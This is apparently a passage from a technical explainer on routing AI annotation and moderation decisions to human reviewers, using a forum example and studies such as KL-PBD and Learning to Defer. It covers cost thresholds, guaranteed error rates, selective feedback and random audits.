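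Missing a real threat on the forum is worse than hiding a joke, so the two errors need different costs. Suppose a missed threat costs 20, a false alarm costs 5 and *p* is the probability that a comment is a threat. Labelling it "not a threat" has an expected cost of 20*p*, and labelling it "threat" has an expected cost of 5(1 − *p*). If asking a reviewer who is always right costs 1, asking has the lowest expected cost when *p* is between 0.05 and 0.80. That band is wider than the 0.3 to 0.7 used earlier, and more of it lies below 0.5, where a comment is probably harmless.

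If the perfect reviewer is replaced by the one from the earlier example, who catches 80% of threats and passes 95% of harmless comments, a review costs 1 + 0.2 × 20*p* + 0.05 × 5(1 − *p*), or 1.25 + 3.75*p*. The band where asking is best shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.43. At *p* = 0.6, hiding the comment costs 2 and asking costs 3.5, and the reviewer's answer couldn't change the best decision. If this reviewer said "not a threat", the probability of a threat would fall only to 0.24. Hiding the comment would still be better, because it would cost 3.8 and leaving it up would cost 4.8.

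### Comparing the agent with the human on each case

A reviewer who errs 5% of the time overall may err far more often on veiled threats and hardly ever on plain insults. Chow's fixed penalty for rejection does not reflect this difference. In *Predict Responsibly* (2018), Madras, Pitassi and Zemel trained a model that accounts for the outside decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses when choosing which cases to pass on, an approach called learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag gave a classifier an extra "defer" output alongside its ordinary labels. They proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, their training method produces a classifier that defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier's own best guess.

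On the forum, the agent might have a 40% chance of mislabelling "You'll get what's coming to you", and the reviewer a 35% chance. Asking reduces the expected loss by only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5, which is less than the review costs. On a comment in local slang, the agent might have a 12% chance of error and a reviewer from the same town a 1% chance. Asking then reduces the expected loss by 1.1, slightly more than the review costs. With a fixed threshold of 0.15, the agent would escalate the veiled threat and label the slang comment itself, and both choices would be wrong.

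To learn these differences, the team needs three labels for the same comment: the agent's, a reviewer's given under ordinary working conditions, and a more reliable one, perhaps from a panel that hasn't seen the other two. Most projects collect only the first two and treat the reviewer's label as the truth. This makes the reviewer's error rate zero by definition, so the model learns to defer whenever the agent is likely to disagree with the reviewer.

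Estimating a reviewer's 5% error rate to within 3 percentage points takes about 200 comments adjudicated with a third label. For ten kinds of comment and a panel of three reviewers, that is 6,000 extra labels, most of them on comments that nobody found difficult. Reviewers also differ from one another, and a change to the guidelines can make their old error rates useless. A small forum can probably do no better than rough estimates for a few broad kinds of comment.

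When data is limited, a system can predict annotators' accuracy from the features of a task. *Task Assignment meets Annotator Modeling* (Moriyama and colleagues, 2026) does this with a model similar in purpose to Raykar and colleagues', then uses linear programming to divide the tasks between people and LLMs, with a limit on how many each can take. The method was about as accurate as the alternatives, but had the advantage of staying within the limits.

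Sometimes the agent is more accurate than one human reader even on a contested comment. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) examines labels meant to capture how a group of people sees a text. One member's answer is unbiased but very noisy. On the earlier comment with a 60/40 split, one reader's yes or no has a standard error of 49 percentage points, compared with 22 for a panel of five. An agent whose estimate is off by 20 points is therefore slightly more accurate than the panel. In the study's tests, one LLM estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct human labels. Sending a contested comment to one reader and storing the answer could make the label worse.

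### Thresholds with a guaranteed error rate

Few teams can credibly estimate how much harm a wrong label does. They may find it easier to choose an acceptable error rate and look for a threshold that meets it.

Suppose the forum's team checks 300 accepted comments drawn at random and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%, so the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. One error in the sample would raise this limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to about 2.6%. These limits are too low if the checker misses mistakes. If the checker catches only four wrong labels in five, the limit when no errors are found is about 1.25%.

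This works for one threshold that the team has fixed in advance. If it tries twenty thresholds on the same 300 comments and keeps the one that looks best, it may just have found a lucky one. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, deal with this problem by testing thresholds in a fixed order:

1. People label a calibration set, a random sample of the kind of items the agent will meet. The agent labels the same items and gives each a confidence score.
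2. Starting from a very strict threshold, a program counts the items above it and the agent's errors among them. It then calculates the highest error rate that is still plausible, as in the example of 300 checks.
3. If that upper limit is within the tolerated rate, the program lowers the threshold a little and repeats the calculation.
4. At the first failure it stops and keeps the last threshold that passed.

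With a tolerated error rate of 5%, made-up results for the forum might look like this:

| Confidence threshold | Comments accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper limit (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.90 | 200 | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
| 0.80 | 300 | 12 | 4% | 6.4% |

The forum should use a threshold of 0.90. At 0.80 the observed error rate is still under 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be above 5%. At least 59 comments must also pass the strictest threshold, because even zero errors among fewer comments can't establish an error rate below 5%.

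The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, the calibration set yields a threshold above which the agent agrees with the human label at least 1 − *α* of the time. In the table, both *δ* and *α* are 5%. The guarantee covers only accepted items, and it treats the human label (the majority label where there are several) as correct. It also assumes that calibration items and later items are independent draws from the same source. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of that assumption by calibrating on answers from one set of chatbots and testing on answers from others. The target still held in more than 90% of runs, but it may not hold under other changes in the data, such as when a forum's users invent new insults.

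In their main tests, Jung and colleagues had LLMs pick the better of two texts. For summaries, they aimed for 90% agreement with people, set *δ* at 10% and repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different calibration sets of 500. Their method accepted 55.7% of the judgments and met the target in 90.8% of runs. Accepting every judgment in which GPT-4 was at least 90% confident covered 89.6% of the pairs but met the target in only 42% of runs. Setting GPT-4's confidence threshold from the observed error rate, with no safety margin, covered 57.7% and met the target less than half the time. The comparison isn't exact, because the full method also used two cheaper models, but the margin doesn't seem to have reduced coverage much.

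A team with a fixed backlog can get a different guarantee from the method in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025), which limits the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset, including the items that experts labelled. The team chooses a tolerated share and a small risk of exceeding it, and experts label a random sample. For each possible cut-off on the agent's uncertainty, a program uses the sample to calculate an upper limit on the errors that accepted items would contribute, as a share of the whole dataset. The program raises the cut-off until that limit exceeds the tolerated share. Experts then label every item with uncertainty at or above the cut-off.

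The program checks thousands of cut-offs but does not need to correct for the chance that one passes by luck. Errors can only accumulate as it accepts more items, so the true share of errors first becomes too high at a single point. The program can go past that point only if its upper limit on that share is too low there, and the chance of that is no more than the risk the team chose.

The guarantee needs no assumption about where the data came from, because the only randomness is in which items the program samples. It does need a complete dataset, so it suits the forum's 10,000 stored comments better than comments that have yet to arrive. *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (2025) describes the guarantee as dataset-level, meaning that it limits the share of errors among all the labels, not among the agent's labels alone. Suppose experts label half of the 10,000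 comments and the tolerated share of errors is 5%. All 500 permitted errors can then be among the agent's 5,000 labels, an error rate of 10%. The guarantee also assumes that the experts are right. If they are wrong 5% of the time, they add another 250 errors, and the true share for the dataset is 7.5%.

Candès and colleagues tested the method on three sets of texts, using GPT-4o's labels and stated confidence. They compared it with sending experts every text on which GPT-4o's stated uncertainty was at least 10%. They set the error limit at 5% and accepted a 5% risk of exceeding it. For the guaranteed method, the table shows the error rate it stayed under in 95% of 1,000 runs.

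| Task | Errors, GPT-4o alone | Expert labels saved, guaranteed method | Errors | Expert labels saved, fixed cut-off | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |

The fixed cut-off broke the 5% limit on two tasks, and a team using it would have had no warning. The guaranteed method kept to the limit, but experts still had to label between 72% and 86% of the texts. Improving the confidence signal helps far more than improving the threshold. On political bias, the saving was 13.8% with one model alone and 8.4% with the other, but it rose to 41.6% when the researchers trained a router to choose between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet for each article and to estimate the uncertainty itself. Both models are now old,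 and stronger ones would probably save more.

### Spending a fixed amount of reviewer time

Often the number of reviewers is fixed. If 800 of the forum's comments pass the cost test but there is time to review only 500, the team should rank them by the loss a review would prevent, (*e* − *h*)*L*, divided by the minutes it takes. If reviewing a long argument would prevent a loss of 4 but take five minutes, the argument ranks below a short comment whose review would prevent a loss of 2 in one minute. The ranking also helps show what extra staff would be worth. If reviewing the highest-ranked comment left out would prevent a loss of 3 and cost 1, the forum should pay for more reviewing.

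Real systems usually rank cases only by how likely the model is to be wrong. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) calls confidence-based selection the dominant way of combining LLMs with people. Its own pipeline for French historical documents instead compares the outputs of independent models and shows people the two answers when they conflict. In *ACT as Human* (2025), one model labels texts or images and a second, the critic, estimates how likely each label is to be wrong. The system then sends people a sample that favours likely errors, sized to a fixed budget for human labelling. None of these methods shows whether a human will do better on the chosen cases.

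The right budget depends on how quickly errors fall as people check more. *CoAnnotating* (2023), an early study of dividing work between people and ChatGPT, plotted accuracy against cost to show the best result for each budget. When the task was sorting a set of news articles by topic, ChatGPT could do about 33% of the work without quality falling below the human level. *TRAE* (2026) found a similar trade-off in labelling companies' environmental, social and governance disclosures. The threshold determined both how much work the system automated and how closely it agreed with experts.

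### A retailer's router and a bank's confidence tiers

An agent can also spend more computing time before it asks a person. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the online retailer Wayfair that chooses among a quick answer, a slower answer with reasoning, and human review. The system decides whether a photo can be a product's main image, which requires the photo to satisfy all 11 business rules. Some rules are easy to check, such as "no added text", and others require judgment, such as whether the product is the main focus.

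Both automated answers come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with reasoning switched off or on. For each product, a small separate model, trained on 6,550 examples that people had labelled before the launch, predicts the chance that the answer without reasoning is right, that the answer with reasoning is right, and that both are wrong. The product goes to a person if the chance that both are wrong is too high or if neither answer is likely enough to be right. Otherwise, the system uses reasoning only when the predicted gain in accuracy exceeds the extra token cost multiplied by a weight. Training raises that weight when the system is over budget and lowers it when the system is under budget.

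These are the results on 1,405 test products:

| Method | Accuracy | Sent to a person | Reasoning tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 68.0% | none | 100% |
| Reasoned answer only | 69.3% | none | 0% |
| Perfect choice between the two answers | 79.1% | none | 86.6% |
| Router using the model's own confidence | 82.0% | 20.0% | 55.2% |
| Differential Reasoning Router | 82.8% | 21.7% | 66.2% |

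Reasoning about every product raised accuracy by about one point, and even a perfect choice between the two answers couldn't reach 80%. Most of the improvement came from human review. Lyu and colleagues count every reviewed product as correct, so 21.7 points of the 82.8% accuracy are correct by definition. The system labeled the remaining products correctly about 78% of the time. Sending the same number of products to people at random would have given about 76% overall, so choosing which ones to send added about 7 points.

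The simple confidence router was almost as accurate, with a difference well within the margin of error, and didn't need the 6,550 training examples. The extra model reduced the number of reasoning tokens by about a quarter compared with the confidence router. That may be worthwhile for a shop with a very large catalogue, but the forum would do better to start with the confidence router.

The products that the router sent to people were clearly harder. Both automated answers were wrong on 51% of them, compared with about 13% of the rest. When the results are broken down by rule, both answers failed only on the five subjective rules. They were both wrong about whether the product was the main focus for 17.4% of products, but they never both failed on checks for text, people or measurements. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that reviewers may disagree about subjective rules, and the assumption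 of a perfect reviewer is least believable for these rules. If reviewers were wrong on a tenth of the products they received, overall accuracy would fall to 80.6%. The system compares the two models with each other but not with the reviewer.

Hegazy, Rodrigues and Naeem (2026), in *MAFA*, report on a simpler arrangement at the bank JPMorgan Chase. Four agents running on GPT-4o propose a label for what a customer is asking about, and a judge agent combines their proposals. The system then puts the label in one of three tiers:

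- High confidence, about 85% of the volume: the system accepts the label.
- Medium confidence, about 10%: it accepts the label and flags it for occasional audits.
- Low confidence, about 5%: a person reviews it.

The system processed about 1.17 million customer messages and cleared a backlog of more than a million. Its labels agreed with human annotators 86% of the time on average. If that figure describes the labels before review, low-confidence labels could account for at most 5 of the 14 percentage points of disagreement, even if annotators disputed every one. The other 9 points would come from the accepted labels, so annotators would dispute at least one in eleven of those. Hegazy and colleagues don't report accuracy by tier, so readers can't tell whether high-confidence labels are 99% or 90% accurate.

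Some of the disputed labels were probably not errors, since the bank's annotators had agreed with one another only 72% of the time. The savings are harder to judge. The headline figure of 5,187 hours a year is based on people reviewing 30% of the labels, but the tiers send them only 5%, and the conclusion gives 8%.

The largest group of errors, 42%, came from questions about products or services that had no category. A reviewer who must choose from the same list of categories can't label those correctly either. These questions should go to whoever can add a category, as with gaps in the forum's guidelines.

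### Routing preference labels

Training a chatbot on preference labels requires choosing the better answer in thousands of pairs. Jung and colleagues' method can divide this work between models and people. It tries a cheap model first, moves to a stronger one if confidence is too low, and abstains if the strongest model's confidence is also too low, so that a person can label the pair. In their test on chatbot conversations, the target was 85% agreement with people, which GPT-4 alone missed by about 7 points. The method labelled 63.2% of the pairs and used GPT-4 for fewer than a fifth of those.

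The confidence score comes from imitating several annotators. The program prompts the model up to five times, each time with a different few examples of preference labels, and averages the resulting probabilities. With GPT-4 on chatbot answers, this score had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.64 for ordinary token probabilities and 0.55 for the model's stated confidence.

People also disagree about the remaining pairs, which is a reason not to send them all to human annotators. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels per pair. An average of 90.2% of annotators chose the majority answer on pairs that the models labelled, compared with 81.5% on pairs where the models abstained. If the majority counts as correct, a single annotator is wrong on about 18.5% of the abstained pairs. With the costs used earlier, this raises the threshold for asking one person from 0.15 to 0.285.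 The developer may do better to ask several people about fewer pairs. Discarding the difficult pairs costs even less, but the chatbot then learns only from comparisons in which one answer was obviously better.

Agreement on each pair may also be the wrong target, because the developer ultimately wants a good chatbot. *Hybrid Preferences* (Miranda and colleagues, 2024) trains a model to predict how well a reward model, the program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, would perform after learning from a given mix of human and AI labels. It then picks the mix with the best predicted performance. Under this method, a pair can be worth sending to a human even when the AI label is fairly likely to be right, if many of the reward model's other judgments depend on what it learns from that pair.

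### When expected cost is a poor guide

The cost rule is hard to apply to rare disasters because it depends on very small probabilities, and no agent's scores are reliable at that level. If missing a real threat costs 10,000 instead of 20, the forum should ask its imperfect reviewer about any comment with more than about a 0.016% chance of being a threat. To confirm that comments just below this threshold are that safe, the team would have to check about 19,000 of them without finding a single threat. Below some point, the score is no longer evidence of risk, even though the calculation looks precise.

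Guaranteed thresholds don't solve this problem, because they limit only the average error, which can stay low even if the agent misses every threat. The team could ask for a separate guarantee that the agent misses fewer than 1% of threats, but the team would then need to test the agent on about 300 real threats. If 3% of comments are threats, the team would have to read about 10,000 random comments to find that many.

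Escalating by content is a better protection. The forum could send a person every comment that mentions a weapon together with a place or time, whatever the agent's score. Some of these reviews would be unnecessary, but the filter works even when the agent is confidently wrong, provided it doesn't depend on the agent's judgment. It is also much easier for the forum to test the filter on known threats than to check a probability of 0.016%.

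Expected cost also combines losses that fall on different people. The forum saves money by skipping a review, while the person whose address appears in the comment bears the risk. Adding these losses is reasonable when they are small and spread across many users. It is much harder to defend when one person may be seriously harmed so that the forum can save a few hundred dollars.

For some decisions, a person has to be responsible even if the agent makes fewer mistakes. Camuffo and colleagues give hiring, performance evaluation and clinical diagnosis as examples. A user facing a permanent ban can reasonably expect somebody to hear an objection, explain the decision and be able to reverse it. A lower error rate doesn't provide any of that. Accountability shouldn't be a term in the formula, because the formula would then still give these decisions to any sufficiently accurate agent. The forum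 should list the decisions that always go to a person and apply the formula only to the rest.

Unlike ordinary reviews, those reviews require the reviewer to have the whole thread, the relevant rule, enough time and the authority to overrule the agent. Someone with eight seconds and an "approve" button isn't really making the decision, especially if the agent's label is already on the screen and influences their answer. If the forum can't provide these conditions for every ban, it should issue fewer permanent bans and leave the agent to make decisions that are easy to undo, such as hiding a comment for a day.

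## Learning when only escalated cases are checked

A reviewer who checks a comment corrects its label and also shows how accurate the agent is on similar comments. The cost rule for escalation counts only the correction, so it gives the forum no reason to check comments that look safe. The forum then learns nothing about the labels it accepts. This is called selective feedback, where the correct answers are known only for the items the agent escalated.

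### How a lucky run can hide bad labels

Suppose the agent reports 90% confidence in its labels for a group of comments, but only 70% of those labels are right. With the earlier costs, escalation is worthwhile whenever accuracy is below 85%, so people should review all of these comments. The agent has to estimate its accuracy from the reviews, and after five of them it uses the share of its labels that the reviewers confirmed.

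The chance that all five labels are right is 0.7⁵, or 17%. If they are, the estimate is 100%, so the agent accepts its own label for every later comment in the group and nobody reviews those labels. If another 1,000 such comments arrive, about 300 get the wrong label, and the estimate stays at 100%.

The overall risk is higher, because the agent updates its estimate after every further review. One mistake in the first five labels followed by two correct ones gives an estimate of 6/7, or 86%, which also ends the reviews. By the seventh review, there is a 34% chance that the agent has stopped asking.

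If early errors make the agent underestimate its accuracy, further reviews correct the estimate. For example, if the agent is 95% accurate on a group but reviewers find two errors in the first five labels, the estimate is 60%, so the reviews continue and the estimate rises. Only overestimates can become permanent, so an agent that relies on its running average will tend to accept too many labels without review.

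### Older versions of the problem

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces this problem to "verification bias" in medicine, which Begg and Greenes described in 1983. If doctors give a definitive test only to patients who already look ill, the results can be misleading about how accurate a cheaper test is for everyone else. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017 under the name "selective labels". Lending is a typical case, since a bank finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) also lists hiring, policing and content moderation. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, relates the problem to bandit problems, in which a gambler sees only the payout of the machine they chose.

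Theorists study a simpler version called "apple tasting", which *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (2024) credits to a paper from 2000. A learner labels each item in a stream 0 or 1 and sees the right answer only after choosing 1, much as someone has to taste an apple to know whether it is good. Spam filtering is a common example, because nobody corrects the filter about a message they never see. *Apple Tasting* (2023) calls a task learnable if the learner's excess mistakes grow more slowly than the number of items. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can also choose which item to label next, as a team with a backlog could.

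*Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that anything learnable in the easiest standard setting is still learnable with this one-sided feedback, even by a learner that makes no random choices. But the learner sometimes has to escalate a case mainly to learn about other cases, and checking it takes a person's time.

### KL-PBD and its lower bound

In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) propose KL-PBD, an algorithm that assumes the agent is inaccurate until reviews show otherwise. "KL" stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and "PBD" stands for pessimistic Bellman deferral.

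The algorithm sorts items into confidence levels and learns the accuracy of each level from reviews. In the experiments, a model answers every question 20 times, and the level depends on how many answers match the most common one. Any other confidence score would work if divided into levels. The score doesn't have to be calibrated, and higher levels don't have to be more accurate than lower ones.

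In each round, at most one item arrives and the cost is

cost = *c*ₕ*B* + *c*ᵣ*A* + *c*ₑ(1 − *A*)(1 − *Y*)

*B* is the number of items already waiting for review. *A* is 1 if the algorithm escalates the new item and 0 if it accepts the model's answer, and *Y* is 1 if that answer is right. The penalty is therefore *c*ₕ for each waiting item, *c*ᵣ for a review and *c*ₑ for accepting a wrong answer.

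If experts have finished *n* reviews at a level and a share *s* of the answers were right, the lower bound is the smallest accuracy *q* for which

*n* [*s* ln(*s*/*q*) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*))] ≤ ln *T* + ln ln *T*

*T* is the horizon, the total number of rounds the system will run. The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as *q* moves away from the observed share. The formula multiplies this divergence by the number of reviews, so more reviews rule out more low values of *q*.

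If every reviewed answer was correct, the bound simplifies to (*T* ln *T*)^(−1/*n*). With a horizon of 50,000 items, five correct answers give a bound of about 0.07, below 0.85, so the reviews continue. The bound passes 0.85 only after 82 correct answers in a row. If the level's true accuracy were 70%, a run that long would occur about once in five trillion attempts.

The full procedure is:

1. Set the lower bound for every level to 0.
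2. Before each decision, add the results of any newly finished reviews and update the bounds.
3. Note the new item's confidence level and the number of items waiting.
4. Calculate the escalation threshold, treating the lower bounds as the true accuracies.
5. Escalate the item if its level's bound is below the threshold. Otherwise, accept the answer.

This caution requires many reviews even when the agent is good. With a fixed threshold of 0.85, a level that is 95% accurate needs about 260 reviews before its bound passes the threshold, and a level that is 90% accurate needs about 1,200. For a forum with only 10,000 comments, the figures are about 225 and 1,050. The forum should therefore use only a few levels, or its reviewers will spend most of their time confirming correct labels.

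### A threshold that moves with the review queue

A fixed threshold ignores the comments already waiting. Escalating one more comment delays those that arrive after it, so KL-PBD uses the threshold

threshold = 1 − *M*/*c*ₑ

where *M* is the cost of the review plus the expected increase in all later costs from making the queue one item longer. The algorithm finds *M* by working backward from the last round.

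In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting item. An expert finishes an item in 35% of rounds, and the queue holds up to eight items. With these settings, the threshold in the last round is 0.69 when the queue is empty, 0.35 when four items are waiting, and 0.09 when seven are. When the queue is full, the algorithm has to accept the answer.

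So with four items waiting, the algorithm would accept an answer that is more likely wrong than right. That makes sense when a customer needs a reply now, but much less sense when a forum is labelling old comments that can easily wait until Monday. The team has to set a realistic penalty for waiting, or the algorithm will accept bad labels to avoid delays that don't matter.

The queue also slows learning, because an escalated comment adds nothing to the accuracy estimate until somebody has reviewed it. In one simulation of 50,000 rounds, Saketos and colleagues made the penalty for waiting 100 times larger. Finished reviews fell from about 25,000 to 11,000, which left the algorithm with less than half as much evidence about when to accept an answer.

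### How the cost of learning grows

Saketos and colleagues measure performance by regret. This is the extra cost compared with the best policy that knows every level's accuracy from the start and uses the same queue. For *K* confidence levels and a horizon of *T*, they prove two upper limits:

- Regret is O(*K* log *T* / *γ*) if every level's accuracy is at least *γ* from the threshold. It grows in proportion to the number of levels but only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.
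- Regret is Õ(√(*KT*)) in the worst case, where Õ means that the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Four times as many rounds then roughly doubles the total extra cost, so the extra cost per round halves.

They also prove lower limits that grow in nearly the same way, so no other algorithm can do fundamentally better across all such problems.

The limits show how regret grows but not much about how large it will be, so a team can't use them to budget for reviews. With the main experimental settings, the first term of the upper limit alone is more than 5,000, while KL-PBD's measured regret was between 100 and 452.

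### Experiments with and without congestion

The experiments used three sets of questions: GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice questions from medical exams). Small Qwen models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters answered them. The researchers simulated 100,000 rounds by drawing questions at random and using the answer key in place of an expert.

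The table shows average regret over 100 runs. A wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, so a regret of 100 is as bad as 100 additional wrong answers. "Running average" is KL-PBD with each level's average accuracy instead of its lower bound. "Score taken as accuracy" assumes that if 80% of a model's answers agree, the answer is right 80% of the time.

| Model and dataset | KL-PBD | KL-PBD+ | Running average | Score taken as accuracy |
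|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 35 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 108 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 40 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 94 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 159 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 75 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

The running average did badly everywhere, and individual runs show why. With the smallest model on NuminaMath, regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs. Runs that escalated less had much higher regret, with correlations between escalation and regret of −0.85 to −0.95 across the nine combinations of model and dataset. This pattern matches the forum example, where an early lucky streak ends the reviews and the mistake lasts for the rest of the run.

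Taking the score at face value beat KL-PBD in two of the six rows. In those rows, the scores were close enough to the true accuracies that learning the accuracies again did more harm than good. On MedMCQA, the score was almost useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, Qwen3-4B was right only 79% of the time. A team usually can't tell whether its scores are reliable without checking some labels.

KL-PBD+ had the lowest regret in eight of the nine combinations. It replaces ln *T* + ln ln *T* with the logarithm of the ratio of a level's appearances to its reviews. With a threshold of 0.85, if a level's first five answers are all reviewed and right, KL-PBD+ accepts the next six but escalates the twelfth, because its bound has fallen to 0.84. After 20 reviews that all found the answer right, the next would come only once the level had come up more than 500 times. KL-PBD+ starts accepting answers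 early and still reviews some later ones, which seems a better fit for a small forum than 82 reviews in a row. However, the two regret limits above are for KL-PBD, so the evidence for the variant's advantage comes only from these experiments.

A separate test, which ran Qwen3-4B on MedMCQA for 50,000 rounds, varied how fast the experts worked. A service rate of 0.2 means an expert finishes a waiting item in 20% of rounds. At a rate of 1, no queue forms.

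| Method | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.35 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.7 | Rate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 66 | 84 | 70 | 81 | 113 |
| KL-PBD+ | 36 | 39 | 31 | 30 | 42 |
| KL-PBD+ without queue awareness | 8,605 | 3,074 | 585 | 285 | 42 |
| Running average | 596 | 1,181 | 1,789 | 2,348 | 2,584 |

Ignoring the queue makes no difference without congestion, but at the slowest review rate an algorithm that does so fails badly because it keeps escalating until the queue is full. The running average takes the queue into account but fails even when reviews are immediate. A system therefore needs separate protection against each problem.

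### From exam questions to annotation

KL-PBD assumes that experts are always right, which is true of an answer key but not of the forum's reviewers. Suppose the agent is 95% accurate at some level, and a reviewer makes independent mistakes on 5% of the comments. With two possible labels, the agent and reviewer agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of comments. The agent therefore looks less accurate than it is, and its bound takes about 990 reviews to pass 0.85 instead of 260. If the reviewer errs 10% of the time, they agree on 86%, and the level may never pass within the horizon. Mistakes that the agent and reviewer share make the agent look more accurate than it is, because they count as correct labels.

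The algorithm also assumes that accuracy at each level stays the same. Once a level's bound is high enough, KL-PBD stops reviewing it, so it wouldn't detect a later fall in accuracy. On the forum, every revision of the guidelines can change the agent's accuracy, so the team would have to discard at least some old reviews each time.

A less obvious weakness is that the algorithm uses only the confidence level, not the text. Suppose the agent mislabels every comment wishing for brake failure, but these are only 2% of the comments at a level where it is otherwise 97% accurate. Overall accuracy at that level is still about 95%, so KL-PBD correctly accepts the agent's labels there based on average cost, and nobody checks those comments from then on. Adding levels based on content could separate these comments from the rest, but only if the team already suspects the problem.

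Finally, exam questions have definite answers, while most annotation tasks have some disputed ones. Repeated answers were also a weak confidence signal in Cook and Song's labelling tests. KL-PBD had low regret on MedMCQA, which suggests that it can cope with a weak signal. But low regret means only that KL-PBD did nearly as well as possible with that signal, and even the best possible policy may accept many errors. The experiments are good evidence about the feedback trap but much weaker evidence about how accurate an annotation project would be.

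### When reviewers never see one kind of post

The shortage of reviewers is far worse on a large platform. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites Facebook figures from 2023 of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about 4 million posts per reviewer each month. In their model, an algorithm decides whether to leave a post up, whether to send it for review, and which waiting post a reviewer should see next. A harmful post does damage for as long as it stays up, so reviewing a long-lived post can prevent more harm.

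If the algorithm knows how harmful each type of post tends to be, it weighs the loss that a review would prevent against the number of similar posts waiting. If it doesn't know, a common approach, called optimism, is to use the highest plausible value for that loss. This favours types with few reviews. Optimism is similar to KL-PBD's pessimism about the model, since both make a review look more valuable when evidence is scarce.

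Lykouris and Weng show that optimism isn't always enough. In their example, half of all text posts are harmful, and text posts stay up for a long time. Videos are harmful 95% of the time but last only 1/96 as long. The text posts arrive first and fill the queue. Reviewing one short-lived video can't prevent much harm even on the most optimistic estimate, so the text queue stays longer and the reviewers keep working on it. They almost certainly never see a video, so the algorithm keeps its starting estimate that videos are harmless on average and leaves them all up.

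In a simulation with 100,000 periods, the algorithm again reviewed no videos. The problem was worst for videos with intermediate lifetimes, because very short-lived videos did little damage and the algorithm reviewed those that lasted nearly as long as the text posts.

An optimistic algorithm accounts for a review's effect on the current post but not for what the label would teach it about thousands of later ones. Lykouris and Weng add a separate queue for learning. When the data don't yet show whether a type of post is harmful on average, the algorithm puts a post of that type in this queue, and reviewers take it next. The queue holds only one post at a time, and the total number of posts sent to it grows with the logarithm of the number of periods. In the simulation, these reviews were enough for the algorithm to learn early that the videos were harmful.

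KL-PBD is less likely to neglect a level in this way. A level with no reviews has a lower bound of 0, so the algorithm escalates it unless the queue is so long that the threshold is also 0. But the forum could easily recreate the problem by always reviewing the most serious comments first. If livestream comments disappear within minutes, they may never reach the top of the list, and the agent could mislabel them for years.

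Lykouris and Weng also assume perfect reviewers and types whose average harm doesn't change, and they test the method only in simulations. They leave open how to handle reviewers of varying quality.

### Checking accepted labels at random

A random audit is a simpler way to get evidence about accepted labels. Suppose the forum's agent escalates 1,000 of its 10,000 comments and accepts its own labels for the other 9,000. Reviewers check a random sample of 180 accepted labels and find 9 errors. The estimated error rate is 5%, give or take about 3 percentage points, so probably between 180 and 720 of the accepted labels are wrong.

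Audits can also restart reviews that an agent has wrongly stopped. In the earlier example, the agent stopped asking about a group after five correct reviews, although 30% of its labels were wrong. If it audits 2% of the comments in that group, it finds an error about once every 167 comments. If the first audited label is wrong, its estimated accuracy falls from 100% to 5/6, or 83%, and the reviews resume.

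Audits waste more effort than KL-PBD does on labels that are fine. In the example, 171 of the 180 checks found nothing wrong. KL-PBD directs reviews to cases where they could change a decision. But an audit can reveal mistakes that nobody thought to look for, such as the wishes for brake failure. It also measures the quality of the finished labels, which the forum needs even if KL-PBD has set its thresholds perfectly.

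Saketos and colleagues did test one method with random reviews. It escalated some items that it would otherwise have accepted, with a probability that fell from 50% at the start to 2% by round 10,000. Its regret was higher than KL-PBD's in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On MedMCQA with Qwen3-4B, its regret was 679, compared with 2,237 for the running average, but on NuminaMath it did worse than the running average. The method also adjusts its thresholds slowly, in small steps, so the comparison doesn't show how well random reviews would work with a better rule.

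Lykouris and Weng object to reserving part of the reviewers' time for labelling, because a fixed share may waste capacity and can't adapt when the number of posts changes. This is a good reason to vary the audit rate. The forum could check 1% of accepted comments on a busy day and 4% on a quiet one, as long as it records the rate that applied to each comment.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

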